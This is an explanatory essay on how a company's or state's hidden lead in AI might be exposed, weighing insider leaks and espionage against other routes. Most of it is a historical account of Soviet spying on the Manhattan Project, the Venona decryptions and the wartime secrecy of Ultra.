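# Espionage and insider leaks as the most likely exposure of a covert AI lead

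## What is a covert AI lead, and what would count as exposing it?

A covert AI lead is a large advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) that its holder, which may be a company or a state, hides from rivals, the public, or both. The idea matters in AI governance because a small number of developers build the most capable systems, and each decides what to announce and when. If one developer pulled far ahead and kept quiet, everyone else would be planning around a false picture of what AI can do. How long that could last depends largely on how the secret would come out, and a common guess is that a spy or an employee would reveal it. History offers some evidence for this guess and some against it. Soviet agents got inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but Ultra, the intelligence that Britain drew from enemy ciphers in the Second World War,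 stayed out of public view until the 1970s.

An AI lead is covert when its holder is much further ahead than informed outsiders suspect. An unreleased model does not always meet that definition, because these outsiders know that developers typically announce a new capability some time after it first exists, and they can allow for the delay. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guesses that the delay is typically three to nine months. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.)

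The same delay can hide very different amounts of progress. At an ordinary pace, six months of silence hides six months of work. If a company's AI systems had taken over the research and progress ran four times as fast, the same silence would hide what outsiders expected to take two years. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, another 2025 essay, predicts something like this, with people inside the companies seeing steady improvement and outsiders seeing sudden jumps. The intelligence explosion in its title is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field of interest.

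That essay also describes a scenario in which a company trains a system that can do most of its researchers' work. The company keeps the system in-house, uses thousands of copies to develop the next one, and continues to sell a weaker model so that customers and competitors see nothing unusual. The author thinks this is somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a government that is very good at security, may own secret data centres, and runs a project that outside inspectors do not suspect exists. A defence ministry might, for instance, recruit researchers from universities and companies, install chips at a military site and give the work an unremarkable name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an ordinary software project could serve as cover. National projects are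 already discussed openly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines what an American one would need, including oversight, and treats the race with China as already under way.

Bostrom also gives a rough idea of how long a lead might last. He compared six technologies for which the superpowers competed, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, and put the nearest follower between one and sixty months behind. A holder that wanted to hide its lead for as long as it lasted might therefore have to keep the secret for anywhere from a month to five years.

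### Why hide a lead, and why look for one

Theft is the most obvious fear. A trained model is a set of files, and a rival that copied them could close most of the gap at once if it had enough computing capacity to run the system. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) raised this fear before a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. The next fear is sabotage. Bostrom expected that a powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project by espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest and, if that failed, might destroy the project instead, especially if the host country had no good deterrent.

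A company may also fear its own government. Bostrom thought that governments would probably try to nationalise (take into state ownership) any project on their territory that seemed close to a breakthrough. His later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that openness about capabilities makes this more likely, because officials can see when and where to step in. Openness about science and code may make it less likely, because it spreads the work over more places. So a company that wanted to stay independent would have a reason to hide how good its systems were, even while publishing a fair amount about how they worked. It may also fear public alarm, which could lead a government to slow the company down or close it.

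A company may also hide a large lead because revealing it could push competitors to spend more and move faster. How much this matters is disputed. The AI Futures Project essayist once believed that announcing milestones would make rivals speed up, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. If that is right, secrecy gains little time, though it would still tempt a leading company that believed otherwise.

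States have long faced a similar choice with weapons. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, studied how states handle secret military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability invites countermeasures, but concealing it brings no political benefit, because adversaries remain, in Green and Long's words, "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". They found that states are more willing to reveal a capability when it is doubtful that the adversary could counter it. By that test, an AI lead seems a poor candidate for revealing, because a rival that learned of it could steal the model or attack the data centre.

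Companies have their own reasons to be open. Impressive products attract investors and recruits, and some founders like to share their work as they build it. A firm that hid its best work would have to cover enormous computing bills with revenue from weaker products or money from a few backers willing to invest on trust.

Governments and independent experts have good reason to look for a covert AI lead. Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to halt the most dangerous AI work, assume that every party would keep watching the others for its own security, and that without a credible threat of detection each may suspect the rest of cheating. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already tells agencies to monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications".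 Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the instruction and pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had caught many policymakers off guard even though its importance had already been noted in some open sources. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on Noahpinion, asks frontier companies to disclose more so that outsiders can model where the research is heading, and notes that OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of its GPT-3 model as recently as 2020.

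### Secret from whom?

A holder can try to keep a lead secret from a rival's intelligence service, from its own government or allies, and from the public, and it may succeed with one audience while failing with another. The AI Futures Project essay gives the example of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress more successfully than from Stalin. The essay predicts that the Chinese leadership will likewise find out about an AI lead whether or not the American public does. It also predicts that a company's leaders will tell the White House early, because a president who already knows is likely to treat a later whistleblower as a traitor. From here on, exposure means the moment when someone the holder wanted to keep out learns of the lead and believes it. Deliberate disclosure does not count, and neither does a rumour that everybody dismisses.

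Exposure is silent when a rival's intelligence service learns the secret without the holder or the public knowing. It is open when the secret becomes public, through the press, a whistleblower, a court or a government statement. Some cases fall in between, as when a government quietly discovers what a company in its own country has been hiding. Silent exposures make the historical record harder to trust, because they may come to light only when an archive opens or a spy confesses. Any list of secrets that were kept may therefore include a few that a rival knew all along.

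The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele called a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding something, and deep when they have no idea that there is anything to find. *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), treats these as two ends of a scale and places a government secret on it according to how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A leading AI company's secrets are always fairly shallow, since everyone assumes that it has unreleased models, and only the size of its lead can be deep. A state programme under a false name could be an entirely deep secret, which would make it harder to discover because outsiders would have no reason to start investigating.

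### What can come out, and by what route

A covert AI lead involves several pieces of secret information, which can be exposed separately. An outsider may learn that a programme exists without learning how far ahead it is. Knowing only that a company has an AI programme is close to worthless, so exposure begins when outsiders learn how far ahead the company is. For a hidden state programme, the discovery that it exists would already be a serious loss. News that a programme has succeeded is useful to competitors even without details, because, as Bostrom notes, showing that an invention is feasible can encourage others to develop it independently.

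Knowing how the system works helps a rival more, though perhaps less than one would expect. In Bostrom's account, a follower that has fallen too far behind may struggle to absorb the leader's methods, and a rival on the wrong technical path may need many months to switch even if it can watch the leader closely. But a thief who steals the model itself and has enough chips gets most of the lead without understanding how it works.

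Any of these could reach an outsider by four routes:

- People: an insider passes the secret to a foreign power or a competitor, discloses it on grounds of conscience, or lets it slip.
- Network intrusion: an outsider breaks into the holder's computers and reads the files or copies the model.
- Physical traces: buildings, heat, power use or chip purchases point to more computing than the holder's known business explains.
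- Use of the capability: the holder acts on its lead, and the results show an ability that nobody knew it had.

An insider here is anyone with authorised access to part of the secret, including contractors and officials. A spy is an insider or infiltrator who works for a rival, and a whistleblower is an insider who reveals the secret because they think keeping it is wrong or dangerous. These routes to exposure can combine, as when an employee gives a password to a foreign hacker. In such cases it makes sense to ask which contribution the outsider needed.

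The claim under test is that people are the most likely of these routes to exposure. It compares the ways a lead might be exposed, but leaves open how often that would happen. Some leads end without exposure because others catch up. From the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. Academics independently found the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, and the British work was confirmed only later.

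### Bostrom's early version of the claim

In 2014, Bostrom asked whether national or international authorities would see an intelligence explosion coming. At the time he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking. He expected them to start once respected scientists believed that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might be close. He thought tracking the leading project would then be fairly easy, since an agency could concentrate on the few projects with the most resources. Stopping all AI research would be much harder, because in his view it needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory needed only pen and paper.

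Bostrom thought an intelligence agency could identify the people likely to be involved. Most capable researchers with a long-standing interest in general AI had published papers, spoken at conferences, posted on forums or taken degrees in well-known departments, and their contacts with one another would lead to more names. Projects designed to be secret from the start would be harder to detect. If one used a software firm as cover, only a careful reading of the code would reveal its purpose, and few people have the skill to do this, so an agency could examine only a small number of suspects this way. Reliable lie detection would make the task much easier. Bostrom would not rule out a total intelligence failure, either because the breakthrough came without warning or because officials didn't understand what they were seeing.

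The remark about personal computers is now the most outdated, because training a leading model takes a large data centre. But Scher's review suggests that Bostrom's worry still holds for the research stage. It cites Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the computing capacity of eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project at the frontier has to run bigger tests, which are easier to notice. Scher's range for the number of researchers worth watching starts in the thousands, with tens of thousands as a reasonable figure, and a large intelligence service could manage a list that long.

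Still, the claim under test depends on a researcher talking, which takes more than knowing who the researchers are. Bostrom mentioned this only in passing, observing that an AI, unlike a firm, has no disgruntled employees to bribe. Later writers gave it more weight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) groups spies, careless leaks, whistleblowers and interviews under human intelligence, meaning information obtained from people, and rates the approach as highly feasible within a year. Scher lists eight measures against covert projects in rough order of priority and puts whistleblowers first. Four of the other seven also depend on getting people to talk or on testing what they say: interviews, lie detection, sting operations, and leaders who publicly encourage reporting.

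That ranking is an informal judgement about costs and benefits, and it assumes better conditions for informants than exist now. Under the treaty that Scher has in mind, the hidden research would be a crime, and an informant could expect an anonymous channel, perhaps asylum for the family, and perhaps a reward modelled on the US securities regulator's programme, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that the people doing the work may themselves be frightened of what they are building. Without the treaty, an insider at a company with a covert lead might still have that motive, but might have no reward, no protection and no broken law to report.

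## How did Soviet intelligence get inside the Manhattan Project?

The people who gave the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union could expect little protection and usually little money, and they risked prison or execution. Most of them did it because they were communists. By the summer of 1945 they had given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, before the American public knew that anyone was building an atomic bomb.

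Very few of the project's own workers knew it either. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a once-secret personnel report that put the workforce at 125,310 at its peak in 1944. Turnover was so high that, by Wellerstein's estimate, about half a million people had taken part by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. Most of them built or ran the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, or the plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most.

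*Life* magazine guessed in 1945 that no more than a few dozen people in the country knew the project's purpose, and that perhaps a thousand knew it involved atoms, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*. The smaller number is probably too low. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist who became a spy, realised what Los Alamos was for once he got there, and presumably so did most of the scientists around him. But even if several thousand people knew the project's purpose, they were only about one in a hundred of those who worked on it. The most damaging Soviet agents were among those who knew, so keeping the purpose from hundreds of thousands of builders and machine operators did nothing to stop them.

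### The first warning came from Britain

Two rival Soviet services sought atomic secrets. One was the GRU, or military intelligence. The other changed its name several times before becoming the KGB, and historians often use that name even for earlier periods. Both benefited from Britain starting work on a bomb before the United States, because Moscow already had spies in the British government.

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, recorded in 2017, the historian describes how Moscow came to target American atomic scientists. In 1940 John Cairncross, who had spied for Moscow since the mid-1930s, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised the British atomic programme. Cairncross passed on the atomic reports that reached Hankey's office. Late in 1941 the KGB's New York station reported gossip it did not understand.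 A physicist at Columbia University had told a friend, a communist doctor, that the Nobel laureate Harold Urey was about to visit London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive. Cairncross confirmed the visit. A few months later Moscow ordered the New York station to make the uranium bomb a priority and sent it the names of American scientists to approach.

Soviet intelligence therefore knew about the atomic bomb effort before the US Army took over the American side of it in the summer of 1942, although Soviet leaders did not yet trust everything they heard. The list of names, however, produced no source inside the project. KGB officers tried for years to reach Robert Oppenheimer, who became director of Los Alamos, but he turned them away. Boris Podolsky, a well-known theoretical physicist, went to the Soviet embassy in 1943 with a paper on uranium enrichment, but he wanted a senior post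 in Russia and did not want to join the project. For a couple of years, most of what the KGB learned about the American work came through Britain, because Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to share atomic research. That agreement gave British insiders access to American work, and some of them were already working for Moscow.

### Four spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging spy, also came through Britain. He was a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis in 1933. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and volunteered his help to Soviet intelligence through party contacts. The GRU ran him in England and handed him to the KGB when he went to New York with a British delegation in late 1943. His new contact was Harry Gold, an American chemist who acted as a courier. So that they could recognise each other, Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and Gold was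 to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers complained that they could not imagine anything more conspicuous, but it worked. From February 1944 Fuchs gave Gold information about gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by forcing it through barriers as a gas.

The KGB lost track of Fuchs for months after he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, until he visited his sister. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, stresses that Fuchs had access to much more than the other Los Alamos spies. As a member of the scientific staff, he attended meetings that covered every major part of the laboratory's work. He had earlier developed the theory behind the control system for Oak Ridge's diffusion plant, so he understood how to make the fissile material as well as the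 weapon. Fuchs went on spying after he returned to Britain in 1946, and investigators identified him only in 1949, from Soviet cables. He confessed in January 1950 and spent nine years in prison.

Hall, too, volunteered. He had graduated from Harvard at 18 and gone to Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he looked for a Soviet agent and eventually gave Sergey Kurnakov, who wrote for a Soviet newspaper, a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion. Hall was a communist, but he also had a strategic reason. According to a KGB file, he said the Soviet Union should follow the bomb's progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a future peace conference. More than fifty years later, he still said he had acted in response to the danger of an American monopoly.

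The Army sent David Greenglass, a machinist, to Los Alamos by chance. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a network that stole industrial and military technology, and knew from the KGB what a large secret project in New Mexico was likely to be. Julius and his wife, Ethel, recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit her husband without attracting attention. She recruited him in November 1944. Greenglass shared the family's communism, but he might never have acted on it if they hadn't recruited him. He worked on moulds for the explosive charges that surrounded the plutonium. In 1945 he supplied a rough sketch of the bomb and twelve pages of notes, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014). He also handed over a piece of the triggering mechanism. The FBI arrested him in June 1950, after Gold identified him.

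Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all reported on the same weapon, so Moscow could check their accounts against each other. This was valuable because a single source might be mistaken or might be feeding Moscow false information for the FBI.

Oscar Seborer was not publicly known as a Soviet spy until *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him from FBI files. He was an Army technician who arrived at Los Alamos from Oak Ridge in December 1944, worked on the circuit that set off the bomb's detonators, and helped monitor Trinity, the first atomic test, in July 1945. His family was deeply involved in communist politics, and he belonged to a spy ring with two of his brothers. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, connected them to Soviet intelligence. It is unclear who made the first approach.

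Accounts differ on how much Seborer gave away. Needleman wrote on a slip of paper, which he then burned, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". A 1947 KGB message described the family group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have supplied more to the GRU before the KGB took over the ring. The *New York Times* argued in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr convincingly rejects this. Seborer knew the firing circuit and something about test equipment, but he had no access to the bomb's chemistry or metallurgy, and his contribution was probably about as valuable as Greenglass's.

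The FBI learned of Seborer because Needleman confided in Jack Childs, a fellow communist who was an FBI informant. By the time Childs reported the conversations in 1954 and 1955, Seborer had been abroad for more than three years and had settled in East Germany. The FBI could not question Seborer's relatives freely without endangering Childs, its best source inside the American Communist Party. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015, and the public learned his name four years later.

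### Koval and Hiskey

George Koval was the only professional intelligence officer among the American spies described here. He grew up in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his communist parents in 1932, studied chemistry in Moscow and joined the GRU. In 1940 he returned to the United States, where his handlers wanted him to learn about chemical weapons. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, he got into the Manhattan Project through US Army decisions that the GRU had not planned. The Army drafted him in 1943, noticed his high test scores, sent him to study electrical engineering and in 1944 assigned him to Oak Ridge.

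Koval's job monitoring radiation there gave him top-secret clearance and a reason to visit much of the site. He reported on the production of polonium, which Los Alamos needed for the initiator, a small device that starts the bomb's chain reaction. In June 1945 the Army moved him to the laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the initiators. The Russian defence ministry's newspaper reported in 2007 that the initiator in the first Soviet bomb followed Koval's recipe. That claim deserves some caution, because historians have seen very little of the GRU's record. Koval sailed for Europe in 1948 and never came back. The FBI opened an investigation in the mid-1950s, for reasons that are still unclear. The public learned of his spying only when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal in 2007.

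Clarence Hiskey, a communist chemist, was the only one of these spies whom the authorities caught during the war. He worked on uranium enrichment at Columbia before moving to the project's Chicago laboratory in 1943. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) dates his work for the GRU to about 1941. In March 1942, he told an old friend over dinner that he was helping to build a radioactive bomb, and the friend informed the KGB. The KGB then tried for a long time to recruit Hiskey, not knowing that he already worked for its rival.

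Hiskey's handler was Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living in New York on a fraudulent claim to Canadian citizenship. A letter from Adams reached Moscow in June 1944 with about 1,000 pages of material and samples of uranium and beryllium, and in August the GRU passed on another 3,869 pages from him. Much of this probably came from Hiskey. But Adams had stayed in Chicago at least eight times before Hiskey moved there, so he may have had another, unidentified source there.

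Army investigators began watching Hiskey in 1944 after a tip that he was a communist, and saw him with Adams. The Army removed him from the project by calling him up as a reserve officer and posting him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. An agent searched his luggage on the way and found seven pages of secret notes. Before he left, Hiskey had arranged for another project chemist, John Chapin, to meet Adams. Chapin later swore that he had refused to hand anything over, but the FBI believed Adams got information from him too.

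Soviet intelligence also had other sources. Russell McNutt, an engineer whom Rosenberg recruited, helped design the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge but would not move there, partly because he had invested in a summer resort in New York State. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working on the joint project in Canada, gave the GRU a tiny sample of enriched uranium. Some Soviet cover names remain unidentified, so any list of the spies is a minimum.

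### How the security system worked, and where it failed

Communist ties were known in several of these cases. Former professors of Hiskey's told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red", but he still got a job in a sensitive laboratory.

The Army checked the backgrounds of applicants and looked more closely at anyone whose record seemed doubtful or incomplete. It also relied on compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the part of the secret that their task required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that employees worked in small teams and could not discuss their work with other teams. It adds that managers split up factory blueprints and bought raw materials from several suppliers so that no supplier could guess the purpose. An agreement of June 1943 listed what information the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos could exchange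 and named the people who could share it.

The Army also watched its staff. The project's own counterintelligence unit grew from 25 officers and 137 enlisted men when it was formed in December 1943 to 148 officers and 161 enlisted men by January 1945 (Tagg, 2013, *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*). Its agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers, and acted as bodyguards for leading scientists. Counterintelligence had some successes. No German spy is known to have got in, and Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, lost his place on the project after an FBI microphone in the house of a Communist Party organiser near San Francisco picked him up offering to help the Soviet Union.

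One reason for the failures was a shortage of talent. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, put speed above everything else. When a security officer reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party, Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Oppenheimer proved trustworthy, as far as anyone has shown, but Hiskey did not. The project was also short of skilled technicians, so the Army assigned soldiers to it by aptitude and training, which is how Greenglass, Seborer and Koval got in.

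Security officers were also watching mainly for spies from other countries. The United States was at war with Germany, and in Haynes's account the Soviet Union ranked fourth among espionage threats, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. Investigators still knew by February 1943 that information was leaking from Berkeley, and Groves took Soviet spying seriously enough to question Oppenheimer about a reported approach. But most of what they caught was at Berkeley and Chicago, and they missed all four spies at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb.

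The Army and the FBI split responsibility for security but did not get on. Groves distrusted the FBI and preferred to use Army investigators. By Haynes's account, the FBI took a couple of years to discover that the Manhattan Project existed, because the Army had not told it. In 1944 both agencies were following Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, without knowing about each other's surveillance, and their agents collided in the doorway of the restaurant where he was meeting a Soviet officer. It is hard to say which spies a united service would have caught. Greenglass is the most likely, since the Army had already identified his brother-in-law as a communist. Hall would have been difficult for anyone to catch, because he approached the Soviets himself during an ordinary visit home.

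Compartmentalisation probably limited the damage that Greenglass and Seborer could do. It worked much less well against Fuchs and Koval, whose jobs gave them access to several compartments. Senior scientists like Fuchs had to hear about one another's work to solve problems together, and Koval, as a radiation officer, had to go wherever there was radiation. Tighter rules would also have hindered the project. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by 18 months, though nobody can check that figure and he was one of the policy's fiercest critics. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, largely because of the security rules.

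The system did much better at keeping the project secret from Americans. In his later book *Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein argues that it was meant to hide the project from politicians and the public as well as from foreign spies. Groves feared that Congress would cut off the money if it learned what he was spending. After the war he told Congress that his security staff had worried mainly about leaks and indiscretions, and much less about disloyalty.

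This concern also protected the spies. The Army could have prosecuted Hiskey for taking secret papers, but a trial would have drawn attention to the project. Officials hesitated to arrest Adams for the same reason, and because they worried about offending a wartime ally. After the war the publicity no longer mattered, but much of the evidence against both men was inadmissible because it came from illegal searches. Adams slipped away from the FBI in January 1946 and reached Moscow. Hiskey never faced an espionage charge.

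As a result, the project stayed secret from the American public long after Moscow had learned of it. Adams had already told Moscow in the 1944 letter that the Americans were working with uranium and plutonium, and had named Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi among the scientists in charge. Harry Truman received a full account of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, and The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) repeats the common view that Stalin knew long before Truman did. The American public found out on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. The silent exposure to Moscow was on a very large scale, and Washington did not grasp its extent until codebreakers began to read old Soviet telegrams.

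### Venona

Venona was the code name for the American effort to read those telegrams. The Army's Signal Intelligence Service had been collecting encrypted Soviet cables since 1939 and began work on them on 1 February 1943, according to Benson's history of the programme for the National Security Agency. The officer who started the work was afraid that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler, and it had nothing to do with the atomic bomb at first.

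A Soviet clerk encrypted a message in two steps. He used a codebook to turn the words into numbers, then added random numbers from a page of a one-time pad, a booklet of which only the sender and the receiver had copies. If the numbers are truly random and nobody uses a page twice, an outsider cannot recover the message. But the Soviets had issued some pages more than once. Suppose a clerk added the same random numbers, *k*, to two coded messages, *m₁* and *m₂*. Subtracting the second cable, *m₂ + k*, from the first, *m₁ + k*, removes *k* and leaves *m₁ − m₂*, which contains patterns that a patient analyst can use to work out both messages.

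Even then, the codebreakers did not have the codebook and had to reconstruct it by guessing what each number meant from how it appeared in different messages. On 20 December 1946, more than a year after the war had ended, the cryptologist Meredith Gardner read part of a cable that revealed Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Analysts eventually decrypted nearly 3,000 messages, many only in part. The deciphered cables date from 1940 to 1948, but those that exposed spies in the United States were readable only up to 1945, according to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department. Venona therefore exposed the spying on the Manhattan Project some years after it happened.

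Even the readable messages identified spies only by cover name. From 1948 Robert Lamphere led the FBI's side of the work, comparing details in the cables with people's careers and travel. Fuchs was fairly easy to find this way, because few senior scientists had worked at Columbia and then at Los Alamos on the subjects the cables mentioned. British investigators questioned him several times without revealing how they knew, and he confessed. His description of his courier pointed to Gold, whom the FBI had already suspected of industrial espionage. Agents searching Gold's home found a map of Santa Fe that he could not explain, and he confessed too. The KGB had broken its own rules by having Gold visit both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip, because it had no other courier free. Gold remembered Greenglass's address, which led agents to Greenglass, who then named Rosenberg.

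The cables identified Hall clearly enough for the FBI, which questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Prosecutors had no other good evidence and could not use the cables without revealing in open court that the United States had read Soviet codes, so they never charged him. The public learned of his role in July 1995, when the government released the first Venona translations, and he died four years later.

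Venona also failed to identify some spies. Codebreakers never decrypted the cable about Seborer's group, and historians know of it only because a former KGB officer later copied extracts from the agency's archives. Koval became publicly known because Russia honoured him. If Soviet clerks had used each one-time pad page only once, and if Needleman had not confided in an FBI informant, Hiskey might be one of the few Manhattan Project spies historians could name.

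### How much time did the spying save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the American test at Trinity. In 1946, the CIA had predicted that this would happen between 1950 and 1953. The Soviet device was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, and there is no serious doubt that stolen information helped to build it. Yuli Khariton, one of the leading Soviet bomb scientists, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

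How much the theft saved the Soviets is less certain. Haynes believes it saved a great deal, because Soviet physicists already understood the theory and building a bomb was largely an engineering problem. The Americans had tried several ways of making the material and found out which ones worked. In his view, the Soviets could avoid the dead ends and manage with a fraction of the money, time and labour. Part of this seems too strong. Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviet project employed about 600,000 people, roughly as many as the American one. The Soviet project was not quicker either. The Americans went from plans on paper in late 1942 to a working bomb in under three years, whereas the Soviets needed four years after the end of the war, although they were working in a country that the war had devastated. It is still entirely possible that the Soviet project would have needed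 far more money, time and labour without the stolen reports.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway gives the best-known estimate, which is that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, so spying saved it two to three years. He bases this partly on the quality of Soviet science. By 1941 Soviet physicists had already done much of the theoretical work on chain reactions, which also helped them make good use of what the spies sent. His estimate is an informed judgement that nobody can test, but he studied the Soviet programme more thoroughly than almost anyone else writing in English.

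Michael Gordin is more doubtful in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). He points out that Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted the stolen data, and he leaves open whether they saved any time. They had a strong reason to be careful, since those in charge thought they might be shot if the first test failed. But Gordin accepts that the spying removed a lot of uncertainty. Checking a design that already works should normally be quicker than inventing one, so the spying seems likely to have saved some time too, and Holloway's estimate of two to three years is a reasonable working figure.

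Soviet planners also learned from the Smyth Report, an official history that the US government published within days of Hiroshima. It described the scale of the project and outlined its methods. The planners used it as a general guide and as a primer for thousands of new engineers, while stolen documents filled in some of what it left out. Holloway's estimate covers only intelligence, but the two kinds of information were useful together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

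Getting the bomb even a couple of years sooner may have mattered a great deal. Stalin had refused North Korea's requests to invade the South, but he agreed in 1950. According to Haynes, he gave three reasons for changing his mind: the Soviet Union now had the bomb and need not fear that Truman would use his, the communists had won in China, and a speech by the American secretary of state had left South Korea out of the area the United States would defend. Without the spies, Stalin would probably have lacked at least the first reason.

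## How did Ultra stay secret until the 1970s, and from whom?

Ultra was the intelligence that Britain, and later the United States, drew from enemy ciphers during the Second World War. Most of it came from radio messages that the German armed forces enciphered on a machine called Enigma. Some of the most valuable came from messages that the German high command sent on a cipher teleprinter the British called Tunny. The codebreaking was centred at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that in March 1944 Bletchley's staff worked on more than 100,000 messages, not counting naval Enigma, and solved the keys for over half of them.

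Very few members of the public had heard of Ultra before 1974, and it has since become the standard example of a huge secret that thousands of people kept. That reputation is fair only with respect to the public. Germany received several warnings during the war and misjudged them, and the Soviet Union had a spy at Bletchley Park.

### How many people knew?

The usual figure for Bletchley Park is about 9,000 people, three-quarters of them women. Accounts differ on whether this was the staff at its peak or everyone who ever worked there. If it was the peak, turnover would make the total higher. *Der Fall WICHER*, a paper by Meyer that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret until 2007, mentions 13,000 workers in "the two cryptanalytic centers", apparently the American army's and navy's centres in Washington, where many of the staff worked on Japanese ciphers. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich,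 2004), a study of the British archives, refers to tens of thousands of people who worked on Ultra or on deception, the organised effort to mislead German commanders.

Estimates of how many people outside the codebreaking centres knew are vaguer, partly because the circle grew during the war. Tordella's review, *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, which the CIA released in 1996, says that only a very few of the most senior English commanders knew the decrypts existed during the Battle of Britain in 1940. Meyer thinks that over the whole war, thousands of people in Britain, the United States and the European and Mediterranean theatres knew that the Allies were reading high-level German signals. He adds that only a handful of codebreakers and analysts knew which radio links were readable, how quickly, and by what method. A careless officer could therefore have revealed that Ultra existed,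 but hardly anyone could have explained to the Germans what was wrong with their machine.

### Wartime precautions

Bletchley's staff worked in separate sections, most of them named after the wooden huts where they started. Hut 6 broke the army and air force versions of Enigma and passed the results to Hut 3, which translated them and wrote reports for commanders. Hut 8 and Hut 4 did the same jobs for naval messages. Staff were not supposed to discuss their work outside their own section. New sections grew up in the same way. The one that developed machines against Tunny began in a single room in April 1943 with one cryptographer, two engineers and 16 members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, and had more than 300 people two years later.

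Managers were more candid with these people than General Groves was with the workers at Oak Ridge. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, reports that those who knew the central secret were also told why it mattered, so that they would understand how much damage a lapse could do. They also swore to keep the secret for life. According to Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, Group Captain Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer in the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6), administered the oath to some recruits.

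Winterbotham also organised the delivery of Ultra to commanders in the field. Bletchley sent its summaries by landline to a radio station, which transmitted them in cipher to a Special Liaison Unit, a small team of intelligence and signals staff attached to a headquarters. A liaison officer took each summary to one of the few people London had cleared to see it, waited while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. By the end of the war there were about 40 of these units. The navy had a separate arrangement, because the Admiralty ran operations from London and could send orders straight to its ships.

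Early in the war, British intelligence hid the source of the reports by attributing them to "Boniface", an invented master spy with a network of agents in Germany, so that an officer who saw one would think SIS had a very good source in Berlin. Commanders also needed a cover story for anything they did with the information. Before attacking a submarine or supply ship that Ultra had located, the Allies would normally send an aircraft to spot it and be seen doing so. In the Battle of Britain, radar was a plausible explanation for how the fighters knew where the bombers were, and Tordella thinks this fooled most of the English as well as the Germans.

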